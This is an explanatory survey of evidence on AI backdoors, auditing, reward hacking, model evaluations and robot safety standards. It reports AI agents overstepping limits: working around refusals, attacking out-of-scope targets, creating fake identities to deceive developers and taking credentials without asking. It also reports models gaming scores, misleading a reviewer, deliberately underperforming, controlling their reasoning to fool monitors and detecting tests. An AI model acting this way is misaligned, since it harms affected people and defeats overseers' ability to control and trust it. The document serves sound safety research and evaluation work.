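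False alarms matter because backdoored models are presumably rare. Suppose a public library holds 10,000 models, ten of which have backdoors, and a scanner finds all ten but also flags 1% of the clean ones. It will flag about 110 models in total, about 100 of them clean, and someone will have to examine each of the 110 by a slower method.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced a scanner that tries to reconstruct the trigger, which gives this second examiner something to check. The scanner relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor and to respond to incomplete versions of the trigger. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and describes the false-alarm rate as low, but the announcement gives no figure. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same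 response. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, it rebuilt a working trigger in most but not all of six cases where models wrote insecure code in varying ways.

Searching a model's output for leaked triggers may miss backdoors that respond to a subject or an attitude. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this approach on a backdoor that reacted to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model produced freely was related to Harry Potter, and it would not have activated the backdoor.

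The evidence supports using scanners to check small and medium-sized models for simple backdoors. TrojAI barely covered models with more than seven billion parameters, and Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved security problem. Even better scanners could not catch every backdoor, because some are provably undetectable even with full access to the model.

### What an outside auditor needs

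An auditor needs a model's weights to run any of these scanners or to read the model's internal activity. *AuditBench* shows that having the weights doesn't guarantee success. But without them, the auditor can only talk to the model, and a model with a well-hidden purpose will behave normally in nearly every conversation.

Training data can reveal a hidden purpose that does not show up in conversations with the model. Lamerton and Roger had a language model rate 100 random samples from each of their training sets for signs of trouble. When one sample in eight was malicious, five of the seven top-rated samples were malicious. When one in 32 was malicious, one of the three top-rated samples was. This works far better than questioning the finished model, because even one malicious sample gives an investigator a reason to look further.

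Finding 250 malicious documents in a large model's training data would be much harder. In each of Lamerton and Roger's three diluted mixtures, two of the roughly 90 harmless samples also got the highest rating, a false-alarm rate of about 2%. The largest training set in the poisoning experiments had 260 billion tokens, or about 155 million documents if all were as long as the malicious ones. At the same rate, the auditor would have to sort through about three million false alarms. Lamerton and Roger acknowledge that an attacker may also be able to write training examples that look innocent one by one.

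A malicious developer could hand over a clean dataset and hide the rest. The auditor therefore also needs the training record: the code, the settings, the order of the data and copies of the model saved during training. With these, the auditor can repeat part of the training and check that the data produces the model. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, points out that a fully public training procedure makes this possible, but published weights alone do not. For example, Souly and colleagues were able to restart the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from its halfway point because its developers had published the code and the saved copies.

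Repeating a leading model's entire training would be far too expensive, so an auditor would have to repeat randomly chosen sections. If the developer tampered with one of a hundred sections and the auditor repeats ten, the chance of catching it is 10%. Malicious data spread through the whole run would be easier to catch, because every section would differ from the record.

If the developer refuses access, outsiders can still test a specific suspicion. To test for a secret loyalty, they can ask the same questions with different names and compare the answers. When testers knew the politician and the triggering conditions, one of Lamerton and Roger's models showed loyalty to that politician in 18% of answers, and to four others in 4–8%. This comparison is essential because ordinary models also say alarming things when pressed in this way. In one set of automated audits, the smallest model showed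 apparent loyalty in 70% of conversations before loyalty training and in 40% afterwards.

The number of conversations an auditor needs rises quickly with the number of suspicions. Testing 50 possible beneficiaries under 50 possible triggering conditions means checking 2,500 combinations, which takes 50,000 conversations at 20 per combination. The developer of a hosted model could also give auditors a different model from the one customers use, whereas everyone can scan the same files if the model is open-weight.

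Users who can't tell whether a developer has hidden a purpose in a model can choose another supplier or limit what the model may do. Rescorla considers a model run on the user's own computer somewhat safer than a hosted one because the user's data stays on that computer, but the model may still act maliciously if someone untrustworthy trained it. He therefore thinks it is critical that both kinds come from trusted developers.

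### Defences against insiders

An honest company may employ one malicious person. Reese and colleagues warn that people with legitimate access can plant triggers or poison data more easily than outsiders can. Most people in such a company support safety, so ordinary controls have a chance of working.

One such control is two-person approval, under which nobody can add data or change training code alone. No reviewer can read 155 million documents, so the second person has to check where each batch came from and who has handled it. This fails if the two conspire, or if the second approves everything out of habit. Logs that nobody can alter let investigators trace a malicious batch to an account and find out which other models were trained on it, but they do not stop an insider.

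Reproducible training lets a separate team repeat parts of a run using only approved data. The results will differ if an insider secretly added something to the original run. This comparison can't detect malicious documents that were already in the approved data, so the control depends on a sound approval process.

These controls are useless when the company's leaders want the hidden purpose, because the leaders can order two people to approve it and a third to delete the logs. Whistleblower protection is meant for that situation. It makes a conspiracy riskier with each person who has to know about it, but it can't help if the few people involved are loyal or if nobody else notices the conspiracy.

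None of the auditing and scanning experiments measured how well these controls work. TrojAI concentrated on finished models, since buyers often can't see how a supplier trained them. The case for the controls therefore rests mostly on reasoning about what an insider would have to get past. A company could test the controls by asking a trusted employee to slip 250 harmless, secretly marked documents into a small training run, and recording which control, if any, stopped them.

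## Experiments on systems that act against their designers' intent

Ordinary training sometimes produces a model that acts against its developer's wishes, even though nobody planted a hidden purpose in it. To study this, researchers put models in situations where they have an incentive to break a rule and count how often they break it. They also try to train the tendency away.

### How a score can reward the wrong behaviour

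Developers train coding agents partly by reinforcement learning. A program scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour that led to high scores more common. The score is a proxy for what the developer wants, and problems start when an agent can raise it without doing what the developer intended.

Suppose a developer wants an agent to write a program that sorts any list of numbers. Nobody can test every list, so the scoring program tries three and awards a point if all three come out in order.

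1. Early in training, the agent tries many approaches. Most are real sorting programs, some with errors. One only recognises the three test lists and prints the right answers.
2. The program with the stored answers earns the point every time, although it cannot sort a fourth list. The real sorting programs earn it only when they have no errors.
3. Training strengthens whatever scored well, so the agent stores answers more often. It may do the same on other tasks if it can see or guess the tests.
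4. The developer notices and adds a reviewer. A program that it catches with stored answers now scores minus one point instead of plus one.

The penalty may stop the cheating or may teach the agent to hide it. If the reviewer catches a fraction *d* of cheats, a cheat earns on average

(1 − *d*) − *d* = 1 − 2*d*.

If an undetected cheat scores 1 point and a caught one scores −1, an obvious cheat that the reviewer catches 95% of the time averages −0.9, so training discourages it. A disguised cheat that the reviewer catches 40% of the time averages 0.2. On a problem where honest work succeeds only one time in ten and so averages 0.1, training favours the disguised cheat. If a caught cheat scored −2 instead, the disguised cheat's average would fall to −0.2, but a better disguise, caught only 10% of the time, would still average 0.7.

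Improving the scoring method is safer. If the scoring program uses fresh random lists each time, stored answers are useless. Such a fix is easy for sorting but much harder for a task such as writing a balanced report, where no program can check the result.

Those numbers are invented, but cheating is common in practice. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested on its cybersecurity evaluations tried to cheat at least some of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of tests. By AISI's definition, an agent cheats when it pursues the goal of its task by doing something that the rules forbid or that lies outside the task's limits. The agents were therefore still trying to do what they had been asked, but in ways they were not permitted to.

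The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on the model it released in September, similarly attributes most of the misalignment in the company's coding agents to two habits. The agents are too eager to finish the task, and they assume that anything not clearly forbidden is allowed.

### OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's own tests each used a different kind of temptation, and in most of them Astra broke rules far less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

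- **A refused command.** In OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, a second AI model reviews risky commands. Each run began just after the reviewer had refused one. The agent could stop or look for a safer way, but it failed if it retried something similar or went around the reviewer.
- **A barrier in the workplace.** The agent met an obstacle such as an "access denied" message and was supposed to respect it.
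- **A honeypot.** OpenAI took some of the hardest problems from a hacking benchmark, where success means retrieving a secret text, and planted a second copy of the secret in nearby equipment that the agent had no permission to attack. Similar problems had led to the Hugging Face incident.
- **A message board.** An agent with a browsing task could reach a simulated board full of instructions to do improper things, such as disclosing private information.
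- **Office work.** The agent used e-mail, sales software and other applications, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. Every task had a safe solution.

| Test | What OpenAI counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused command | Attempts to get round the refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Barrier in the workplace | Attempts to work around it | 64% | 19% |
| Honeypot | Substantial attacks on it | 55.4% | 0% |
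| Message board | Following the improper instructions | 52% | 0% |
| Office work | Misaligned outcomes | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Office work, with rules on when to ask the user | Misaligned outcomes | 8.0% | 3.0% |

OpenAI built the first two tests after Astra's training had finished, so the model could not have learned them. It also did not train Astra on honeypots designed to resemble the third test, but it did penalise cheating on other tasks during training. The results are therefore some evidence that penalties can produce restraint that carries over to new situations. But a model that had learned to avoid suspected traps would also score zero on the honeypot. OpenAI warns that the result covers only two planted services and does not establish that Astra would stay within every limit.

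In the last two rows, telling the agent when it must ask for approval removed more than half of Sol's failures but only about a tenth of Astra's. Better training and the approval rules seem to prevent many of the same failures, so combining them for defence in depth helps less than their separate results would suggest.

OpenAI also tried to estimate how Astra would behave in ordinary use. It took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to Codex and had both models redo the final turn of each conversation. A language model simulated the replies from other software. A monitor rated the severity of each result from 0 to 4. Level 3 means conduct that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking.

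Astra received 34 flags at level 3, compared with 73 for Sol. If the flags are independent, the difference is too large to be chance, though the true reduction could be from about 30% to 70%. In one flagged case, a user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra took a secret key from a running service's settings and used it to read messages without asking permission. Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials, although its total was lower.

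Thirty-four flags in 54,218 tasks is about 630 per million. OpenAI says the simulation is better evidence about use inside the company than about use by customers, whose tasks differ.

### AISI's supply-chain simulation

AISI got a much less favourable result when it tested Astra before release. It simulated a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker puts malicious code into software that other people's systems depend on. AISI gave the agent a difficult hacking challenge on which earlier attempts had failed. Internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, but other language models simulated everything the agent could reach, so it could not harm a real system. OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which normally block such activity, were off.

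OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack on a target outside the challenge in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. In some runs, Astra created fake identities to deceive software developers or used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. AISI reports that Astra took unsanctioned actions more often than earlier OpenAI models.

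OpenAI's system card has a lower figure from AISI's tests, 60 of 499 runs (12%). The counts may come from different versions of the test or different definitions of an attack, so neither should be treated as a fixed property of the model.

The system card reports that AISI's instructions in the 499 runs did not mention whether the internet was in bounds. When AISI ruled it out more explicitly, attacks fell to two in 500. Most of Astra's attacks in the first version therefore depended on ambiguity about what it was allowed to do, which a careful operator could remove. But an operator has to think of each prohibition in advance, and even the explicit wording did not stop every attack.

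In a subset of runs more likely to produce violations, Astra's written reasoning discussed the scope of the task every time, so it had not simply overlooked the limits. It often asked the user for permission, which GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never did, and received an automated reply telling it to use its own judgement. In some runs it went ahead after noting that the reply was probably automated. This behaviour fits the definition of a rogue system better than most of the failures in OpenAI's tests, because the model's own reasoning included the information that the target was out of bounds.

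Astra did better than Sol on OpenAI's honeypot and worse on AISI's simulation, although both tests used hard hacking problems and tempted the model to attack something outside its task. A developer with only the honeypot result would have been too optimistic about Astra. In AISI's other tests, Astra never sabotaged AI safety research unprompted and rarely refused to help with it.

### Models that recognise a test

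Such results are harder to interpret if a model knows it is being tested. Apollo Research, one of Astra's outside evaluators, found that the model wrote about being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. At Astra's highest setting, the figure was 50.6%.

Suppose a model misbehaves with probability *p* when it believes a situation is real, never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and recognises a fraction *a* of tests. The rate that testers measure is then

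(1 − *a*) × *p*.

If *a*, the share of tests that the model recognises, is 50%, the true rate is twice the measured one; if *a* is 99%, it is a hundred times the measured one. Researchers could easily correct for this if they knew *a*, but they can count only the suspicions that a model writes down, so they may underestimate it.

In one of Apollo's tests, a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models, GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000. If Astra always behaved well when it recognised the test, its rate in the remaining runs would be 0.34% if it recognised the test half the time and 17% if it did so 99% of the time. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth. Apollo had three days for its tests and could see the model's reasoning on only two of those days. It concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence either that Astra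 was aligned or that it was misaligned.

More realistic tests reduce evaluation awareness but do not remove it. In OpenAI's replay of its employees' coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model had expressed a suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is reassuring, though the check covers only suspicions the models expressed.

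Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. Sol sometimes reasoned about how the honeypot had been constructed, yet attacked it in more than half of all runs. A model may also be careless because it thinks nothing in a simulation matters. In AISI's supply-chain test, Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only when it correctly believed the targets were fake, the 29.2% would be weak evidence of what it would do on the real internet. AISI was still investigating this when OpenAI published the system card. However, the card notes that in earlier security incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting out of scope.

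### Reading a model's reasoning

If developers cannot tell from a model's behaviour whether it is putting on an act for its testers, they can look at its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. In mid-2025, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper that called this a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor agents, according to Gizmodo. OpenAI's tests of Astra suggest that the method is indeed fragile.

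OpenAI measures "monitorability" by having a second AI model, the monitor, answer a question about what the first one did, such as whether it cheated. The score reflects both how many bad cases the monitor catches and how many innocent cases it clears, so a monitor that flags everything does not score well. OpenAI compared monitors that could see only the reasoning, only the actions, or both.

Monitors that saw only the models' reasoning did worse on Astra than on Sol for most reasoning lengths. Monitors that saw everything also did worse on Astra. Monitors that saw only the actions did better on Astra, but not always for a good reason. In one test where both models leaked the same confidential figures, Astra's leaks were easier to catch because it hid them less skilfully.

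OpenAI attributes most of the decline to Astra writing less. Its written reasoning is often short and sometimes nearly empty. In most tests the gap narrows or closes when it writes more, though a gap remained in two. Astra can also do more without writing anything down, and AISI's evaluations suggest that the length of task it can manage this way may have grown about tenfold. OpenAI does not plan to offer a version with written reasoning switched off, but a monitor can check only the actions when misbehaviour requires no written reasoning.

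Astra has also become much better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI asked models to solve problems while following rules about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 in 1.7%. In one example, Astra was told not to think about the question, so it wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and still gave the right answer. A model with this ability could, in principle, write reasoning that misleads a monitor.

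OpenAI told Astra to carry out sabotage in a copy of the company's systems without the monitors noticing. Astra was considerably better than Sol at evading a monitor that had access only to the model's reasoning. A strict monitor designed for the test, with access to everything, caught almost every case, but OpenAI chose it with little concern for false alarms. The monitoring system OpenAI actually uses sometimes did not give the sabotage a high enough priority to alert the company's security team. Astra could also deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being caught.

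OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) emphasises that these findings come largely from tests in which Astra had instructions to evade monitoring, and that Astra is less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions overall. OpenAI also found no evidence that the model can hide the reasoning a task requires inside unrelated text, so tasks that need long written reasoning should still leave traces. These points limit the danger, but a developer needs monitoring most when its other evidence of alignment is wrong, so good alignment scores cannot fully make up for weaker monitoring.

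The decline also weakens some of the favourable evidence. The monitor in OpenAI's replay of coding tasks judged misalignment from the model's reasoning, so Astra may have received fewer flags partly because its reasoning revealed less. This is unlikely to explain the whole difference, since serious flags usually involve visible actions such as deleting data. It could matter more for deception, which is harder to recognise from actions alone. Counts of evaluation awareness have the same weakness, because they depend on the model writing down its suspicions. Transformer also considers the combination of evaluation awareness, reduced monitorability and control over reasoning worrying.

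Researchers do not yet know what caused the change. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not significantly reward or penalise the content of the reasoning directly, which would be the obvious way to teach a model to conceal things. It is also quite confident that Astra's new architecture did not cause the model's greater control over its reasoning. The architecture passes information repeatedly through the same layers of the network, so the model can do more computation before it writes anything. Several outside experts told Fortune (2026) that they feared other companies would copy the design and take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard.

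OpenAI says it will not let monitoring worsen past a certain limit unless it finds new ways to demonstrate alignment. It is investigating alternatives, including monitors that read the model's internal activity.

### Repairing known failures automatically

In the most encouraging recent experiment on training misbehaviour away, AI agents did the research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave teams of agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known problems, including deception, reward hacking, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each problem, five agents read the research literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open-weight model. Each attempt trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor. The agents could see one another's results but could not copy answers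 from a stronger model.

Success meant improving on three to five public tests for the problem without a significant loss of ability in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. For each test, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap to a perfect score the new method closed:

*closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)*.

They then took the geometric mean of these fractions. If a method closes 90% of the gap on one test, 60% on another and none on a third, the ordinary average is 50%, but the geometric mean, which is the cube root of the three fractions' product, is zero. The agents therefore could not succeed by doing very well on one test and ignoring another.

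The agents improved on all ten problems. The top method for each also beat the original model on a test the agents had never seen. If each comparison had been a coin toss, ten wins out of ten would happen about once in a thousand times. The chosen methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. On almost every problem, they reduced misbehaviour in Petri, an auditing tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke it. When the agents worked with only one test instead of several, the improvement did not generalise.

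A "mitigated" problem may be only partly fixed. In two runs on flattery, for example, the agents' methods closed 23.3% and 29.4% of the gap to a perfect score.

The agents also did better than human experts, though the comparison favored the agents. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours. The ideas covered seven of the ten problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven. But the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' best score was the highest of roughly 150, some of which would be high by luck. The agents also cost much less, at about $4 an hour to run compared with $150 an hour for a researcher.

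In a test closer to what a leading developer would do, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After 60 hours, the model trained on this data scored 65% on a Petri alignment audit, using only about 2,400 examples. The released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The audit covered the same ten problems that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix, so the similar scores do not mean that the two models were equally safe in other respects.

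Chen and colleagues also confirmed cheating by the automated researchers in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. Ten wrote training data that imitated the tests, and eight tried to mislead the program that reviewed their proposals (some did more than one of these). None of the reported methods came from cheating, but the eight cases are a small real example of agents hiding a rule violation to get a better score. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that agents more intent on reward could tamper with the scoring.

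These methods carry over to new examples of a known problem, but nobody has shown that they work on a problem not yet identified. The agents need a test to improve against, and no test exists for a new failure. A new failure may also appear only in work that lasts for days, which would make each attempt far slower than half an hour of training. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict which new failures the next generation of systems will have, and building tools to turn a few examples of a new failure into a realistic test. They did not check whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which could bring reward hacking back.

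In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn that automated research on questions without a clear test may contain systematic errors that neither the agents nor human reviewers notice. This could happen even if the agents are not attempting sabotage. The developer would then be confident in a system that is not aligned, which is more dangerous than knowing that the research has failed. Chen and colleagues accept the distinction between questions with and without a clear test, and chose problems with public tests partly for that reason.

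If known failures become this easy to fix, the delay in safeguarding against them could shrink from months to days. Most of the remaining time would then go to finding new failures.

### Are the tests contrived?

Many of these experiments use unusual situations. The honeypot test uses problems so hard that Astra solved only 1.3% of them, and OpenAI repeatedly revised its message-board test to provoke the behaviour it was looking for. A critic can reasonably object that a model that misbehaves in these tests may never do so when customers use it, and may even be responding as if the test were a game.

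The objection is right that the 29.2% rate in AISI's simulation can't be taken as the rate at which Astra attacks outsiders in real tasks, or even in real hacking tasks. But testers looking for rare failures, like engineers putting extra weight on a bridge, want to find out what conditions cause failure and then judge how likely those conditions are.

Models have behaved similarly outside a simulation, although this is not direct evidence about Astra. AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models with live internet access, and found that in ten runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Of the 19 such actions, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber classifiers off.

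Those agents were still working on a hacking challenge, so the incident is more relevant to testing and security work than to everyday uses such as help with a spreadsheet. Developers regularly create the dangerous combination of a capable agent, a very hard hacking task, weakened safeguards and a possible route to the internet. The simulation is fairly realistic for that kind of work.

An experiment that finds misbehaviour is good evidence that a model can behave that way under the stated conditions. To estimate how often a deployed system would cause harm, a developer also needs to know how often those conditions arise and how many attempts the safeguards would stop. AISI tested the model without its standard safeguards, which OpenAI designed to block the conduct AISI observed. AISI advises isolation and monitoring, but warns that both could become less reliable as models get better at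 escaping and harder to oversee.

An experiment that finds no misbehaviour is weaker evidence than one that finds some. AISI based its supply-chain test on earlier incidents and says that finding failures that have not occurred in previous models remains an open technical problem.

OpenAI already has a more capable model than the one in these experiments. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved a simulated company network in all 12 attempts. AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to do this. An agent this skilled could do more damage if it went out of scope, so the results for GPT-6 Astra cannot replace new alignment tests.

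## Physical robots: standards, tests and accidents

People can stop a factory robot without relying on the program that controls it, a safeguard that most software agents lack. In the simplest arrangement, an emergency button opens an electrical circuit and cuts power to the motors. Opening a gate in the safety fence or breaking a light beam triggers a similar stop. Many newer robots use a small safety controller with its own software instead of a plain circuit. The controller only has to check a few signals, such as whether the gate is open, so engineers can analyse it far more thoroughly than the program that plans the robot's work.

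### How reliable the stop has to be

Engineers call each of these protections a safety function. The international standard ISO 13849 grades safety functions from *a* to *e* by how often they fail in a way that leaves people unprotected. According to a guide by IFA (2017), the research institute of Germany's accident insurers, designers choose the grade by asking whether an injury could be permanent, whether people are often in the danger zone, and whether they could get out of the way. A hazard with the worst answer to all three questions needs grade *e*.

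Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)* lists the permitted failure rates. If a function fails at a constant rate λ, the chance of at least one dangerous failure in *t* hours is

1 − e^(−λ*t*).

The last column of the table applies this to a robot that runs day and night for 20 years (175,200 hours) without anyone repairing or replacing the function.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Chance of at least one in 20 years |
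|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 83% to nearly 100% |
| b | 3 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 41% to 83% |
| c | 1 in a million to 3 in a million | 16% to 41% |
| d | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | 1.7% to 16% |
| e | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 0.2% to 1.7% |

A separate standard, ISO 10218, applies these levels to industrial robots. Its 2011 edition required level *d* and a design in which no single fault disables the function. Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025), in *New standards for industrial robots*, explain that the 2025 revision also accepts other designs if the rate of dangerous failures is below 4.43 per ten million hours, or about one in 258 years of continuous running. A robot at this limit would have a 7.5% chance of a dangerous failure in 20 years, and 10,000 such robots would have about 39 a year in total. Most of these failures would hurt nobody,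 because an accident happens only if someone needs the stop before a technician finds the fault.

The revision is more lenient with very weak robots. Level *b* is enough if the moving parts weigh no more than 10 kg, cannot exceed 250 millimetres per second and cannot press with more than 50 newtons (roughly the weight of a 5 kg bag). Ferraro and colleagues note that 50 newtons is below the pain threshold for every body part that researchers in Mainz tested. These robots are safe mainly because they are too weak to do much harm, so their electronics matter less.

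The revision suggests a default level for each safety function in a complete installation. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* lists level *c* for the emergency stop and level *d* for the protective stop, which sensors trigger. The protective stop probably needs the higher level because it protects people every day, whereas the emergency stop only helps if somebody notices the danger and reaches the button.

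Nobody could confirm such rates by testing alone, because by the rule of three it would take almost 7 million hours without a failure, or about 770 years. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the known lifetimes of the components, how they are connected and how often the system checks itself. Suppose that two separate channels can each stop a robot, that each fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours, and that a daily self-test finds every fault. The robot is unprotected only if both channels fail within the same day, which happens about 2.4 times in a billion hours. But if 2% of failures come from a shared cause, such as overheating, both channels fail together 200 times in a billion hours. IFA therefore stresses that two-channel designs need specific measures against shared causes of failure.

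This calculation is possible because relays and switches are simple, and manufacturers have records of how thousands of identical ones wore out. It does not cover a gap in a fence or tampering with the settings. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual from the American workplace safety regulator, suggests monitoring a checksum, a short number calculated from the safety settings, to see whether anyone has changed them. This helps against carelessness and some outsiders, but a malicious installer who controls both the settings and the checks could still defeat it.

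### When switching off is dangerous

Cutting the power makes a robot safe only if it can stand still without power. A two-legged robot stays upright by constantly adjusting its joints, so it may fall if the motors stop.

A rough calculation shows how serious this is. Treat the robot as a stiff, uniform rod of length *L* that topples from upright without slipping. The energy it loses in height turns into rotation, and its top hits the floor at a speed of

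√(3*gL*),

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. For a robot 1.7 metres tall, this is about 7 metres per second, or 28 times the 250 millimetres per second that ISO 10218 sets as the reduced speed for work close to people. A real robot might crumple and land more slowly, but it is also heavy, and the person who pressed the button may be standing beside it.

A designer could make the robot kneel or sit before the power goes off. This safeguard would depend on the battery, motors and balance controller all working, and a fault in one of them may be the reason for the stop. Keeping people farther away than the robot could fall avoids the problem but prevents the close work companies want humanoids for. A wheeled base that stays upright without power also avoids it, though the robot then can't climb stairs.

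Existing standards do not fully cover humanoid robots. According to a proposal published by BSI, the British standards body, the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot moving around, and the standard for service robots does not apply to industrial sites. Prather adds in *The Future of Humanoid Standards* that existing standards overlook how untrained people will interact with humanoids.

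A new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill part of this gap. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3, told ZDNet Korea (*"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*) that the industry could not easily agree on what a humanoid is. The standard therefore covers every industrial mobile robot that has to keep balancing, whether it has two legs, four legs or wheels. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it. Work began in May 2025 and publication is planned for around May 2028, which Franklin called fast for a standard. By June 2026 it had reached the committee draft stage, according to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The draft covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. A second part will cover fitting these robots into particular workplaces.

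Companies aren't waiting for the international standard. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports that Chinese developers had produced more than 400 humanoid models by July 2026, and that the government wants humanoids in regular use in representative workplaces by the end of the year. If that happens, they will be in use about 16 months before the international standard is due, although companies can still do their own risk assessments and keep people at a distance in the meantime. China's industry ministry has drafted a plan for at least 100 standards of its own by 2028, including some on safety and ethics. Sárosi's *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (2025) reviewed 121 studies and also found that standards lag behind the technology. Most of the studies concerned physical safety, and fewer dealt with cybersecurity,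 which matters more if someone wants to take control of a robot.

### Robots that take instructions in words

Limits on speed and force don't prevent every kind of harm. A slow, weak robot could still put a bottle of bleach within a child's reach. Developers who use language models to decide what robots should do have to test whether the models recognise such dangers.

*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) describes one such test, Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark. A model receives a description of a situation, sometimes with an image, and an instruction for the robot. It then judges whether following the instruction would be desirable, and the researchers compare its answer with human judgements. They repeat the test with a "constitution", a written list of rules for the model to apply. The constitutions range from Isaac Asimov's three fictional laws to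 longer lists that a model generates and then amends.

Amendments are useful because short rules are often too broad. A rule against handling sharp objects would prevent a robot from chopping vegetables. Asimov's first law, which forbids a robot from letting people come to harm through inaction, might require it to take away a smoker's cigarettes. A more specific rule avoids these results but may not fit situations its writer did not expect.

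The best generated constitution reached 84.3% agreement with people, higher than the human-written constitutions or no constitution, but the model still disagreed with people in about one case in six. The benchmark deliberately includes difficult situations, so a robot would probably make fewer mistakes in ordinary work. But even if a robot made ten decisions an hour and only one in 10,000 was a dangerous misjudgement, it would make one dangerous error per 1,000 hours. That is more than 2,000 times the rate ISO 10218 allows for a stop function, so a constitution can improve a robot's choices but can't replace the stop function.

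Hundt and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, tested several language models on decisions a robot might face. In one group of tests, they varied the personal characteristics of the people in tasks such as security, rescue and assigning work. For example, models labelled people described as "mute" untrustworthy, but not people described as "able-bodied". In another group, models accepted dangerous or unlawful free-form instructions, including instructions to take away a person's mobility aid. The models are now old and did not control physical robots, so the results don't show how often a current robot would do these things. They do show a kind of harm that limits on speed and force cannot prevent, such as a robot rescuing one person and ignoring another because of a disability.

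### What has injured people so far

The longest American record of robot deaths comes from Larry Layne of the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) reports 41 deaths in 26 years. Layne searched a national census of workplace deaths for words such as "robot" and "driverless", then read each description to confirm that a robot was involved. The search could have missed cases whose descriptions did not mention a robot, especially in the earlier years, when descriptions were shorter.

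In 32 of the 41 cases, a robot moving under its own power struck or otherwise made direct contact with the person. At least 24 deaths happened during maintenance. When the records described the work, it was usually clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. Maintenance workers often have to go inside the fence, where the usual protection may be off. OSHA also lists time pressure as a cause of accidents, because people hurrying to restart production may skip the shutdown procedure.

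Deaths stayed fairly steady, at seven to nine in each five-year period from 1998, while worldwide annual installations of industrial robots rose from about 50,000 in 1993 to 400,000 in 2017. Deaths per robot therefore probably fell, though Layne did not calculate an American rate.

Injuries are more common. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, found 1,076 claims, of which 85% involved no more than seven days off work. Annual claims fell by 51% over the period, and those for longer absences fell by 61%. About a fifth of the claims were for overexertion and similar strains, such as hurting one's back while loading parts, so "robot-related" doesn't always mean that a robot hit someone. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counted 369 accidents in Korea that injured operators between 2009 and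 2019, nearly all in manufacturing.

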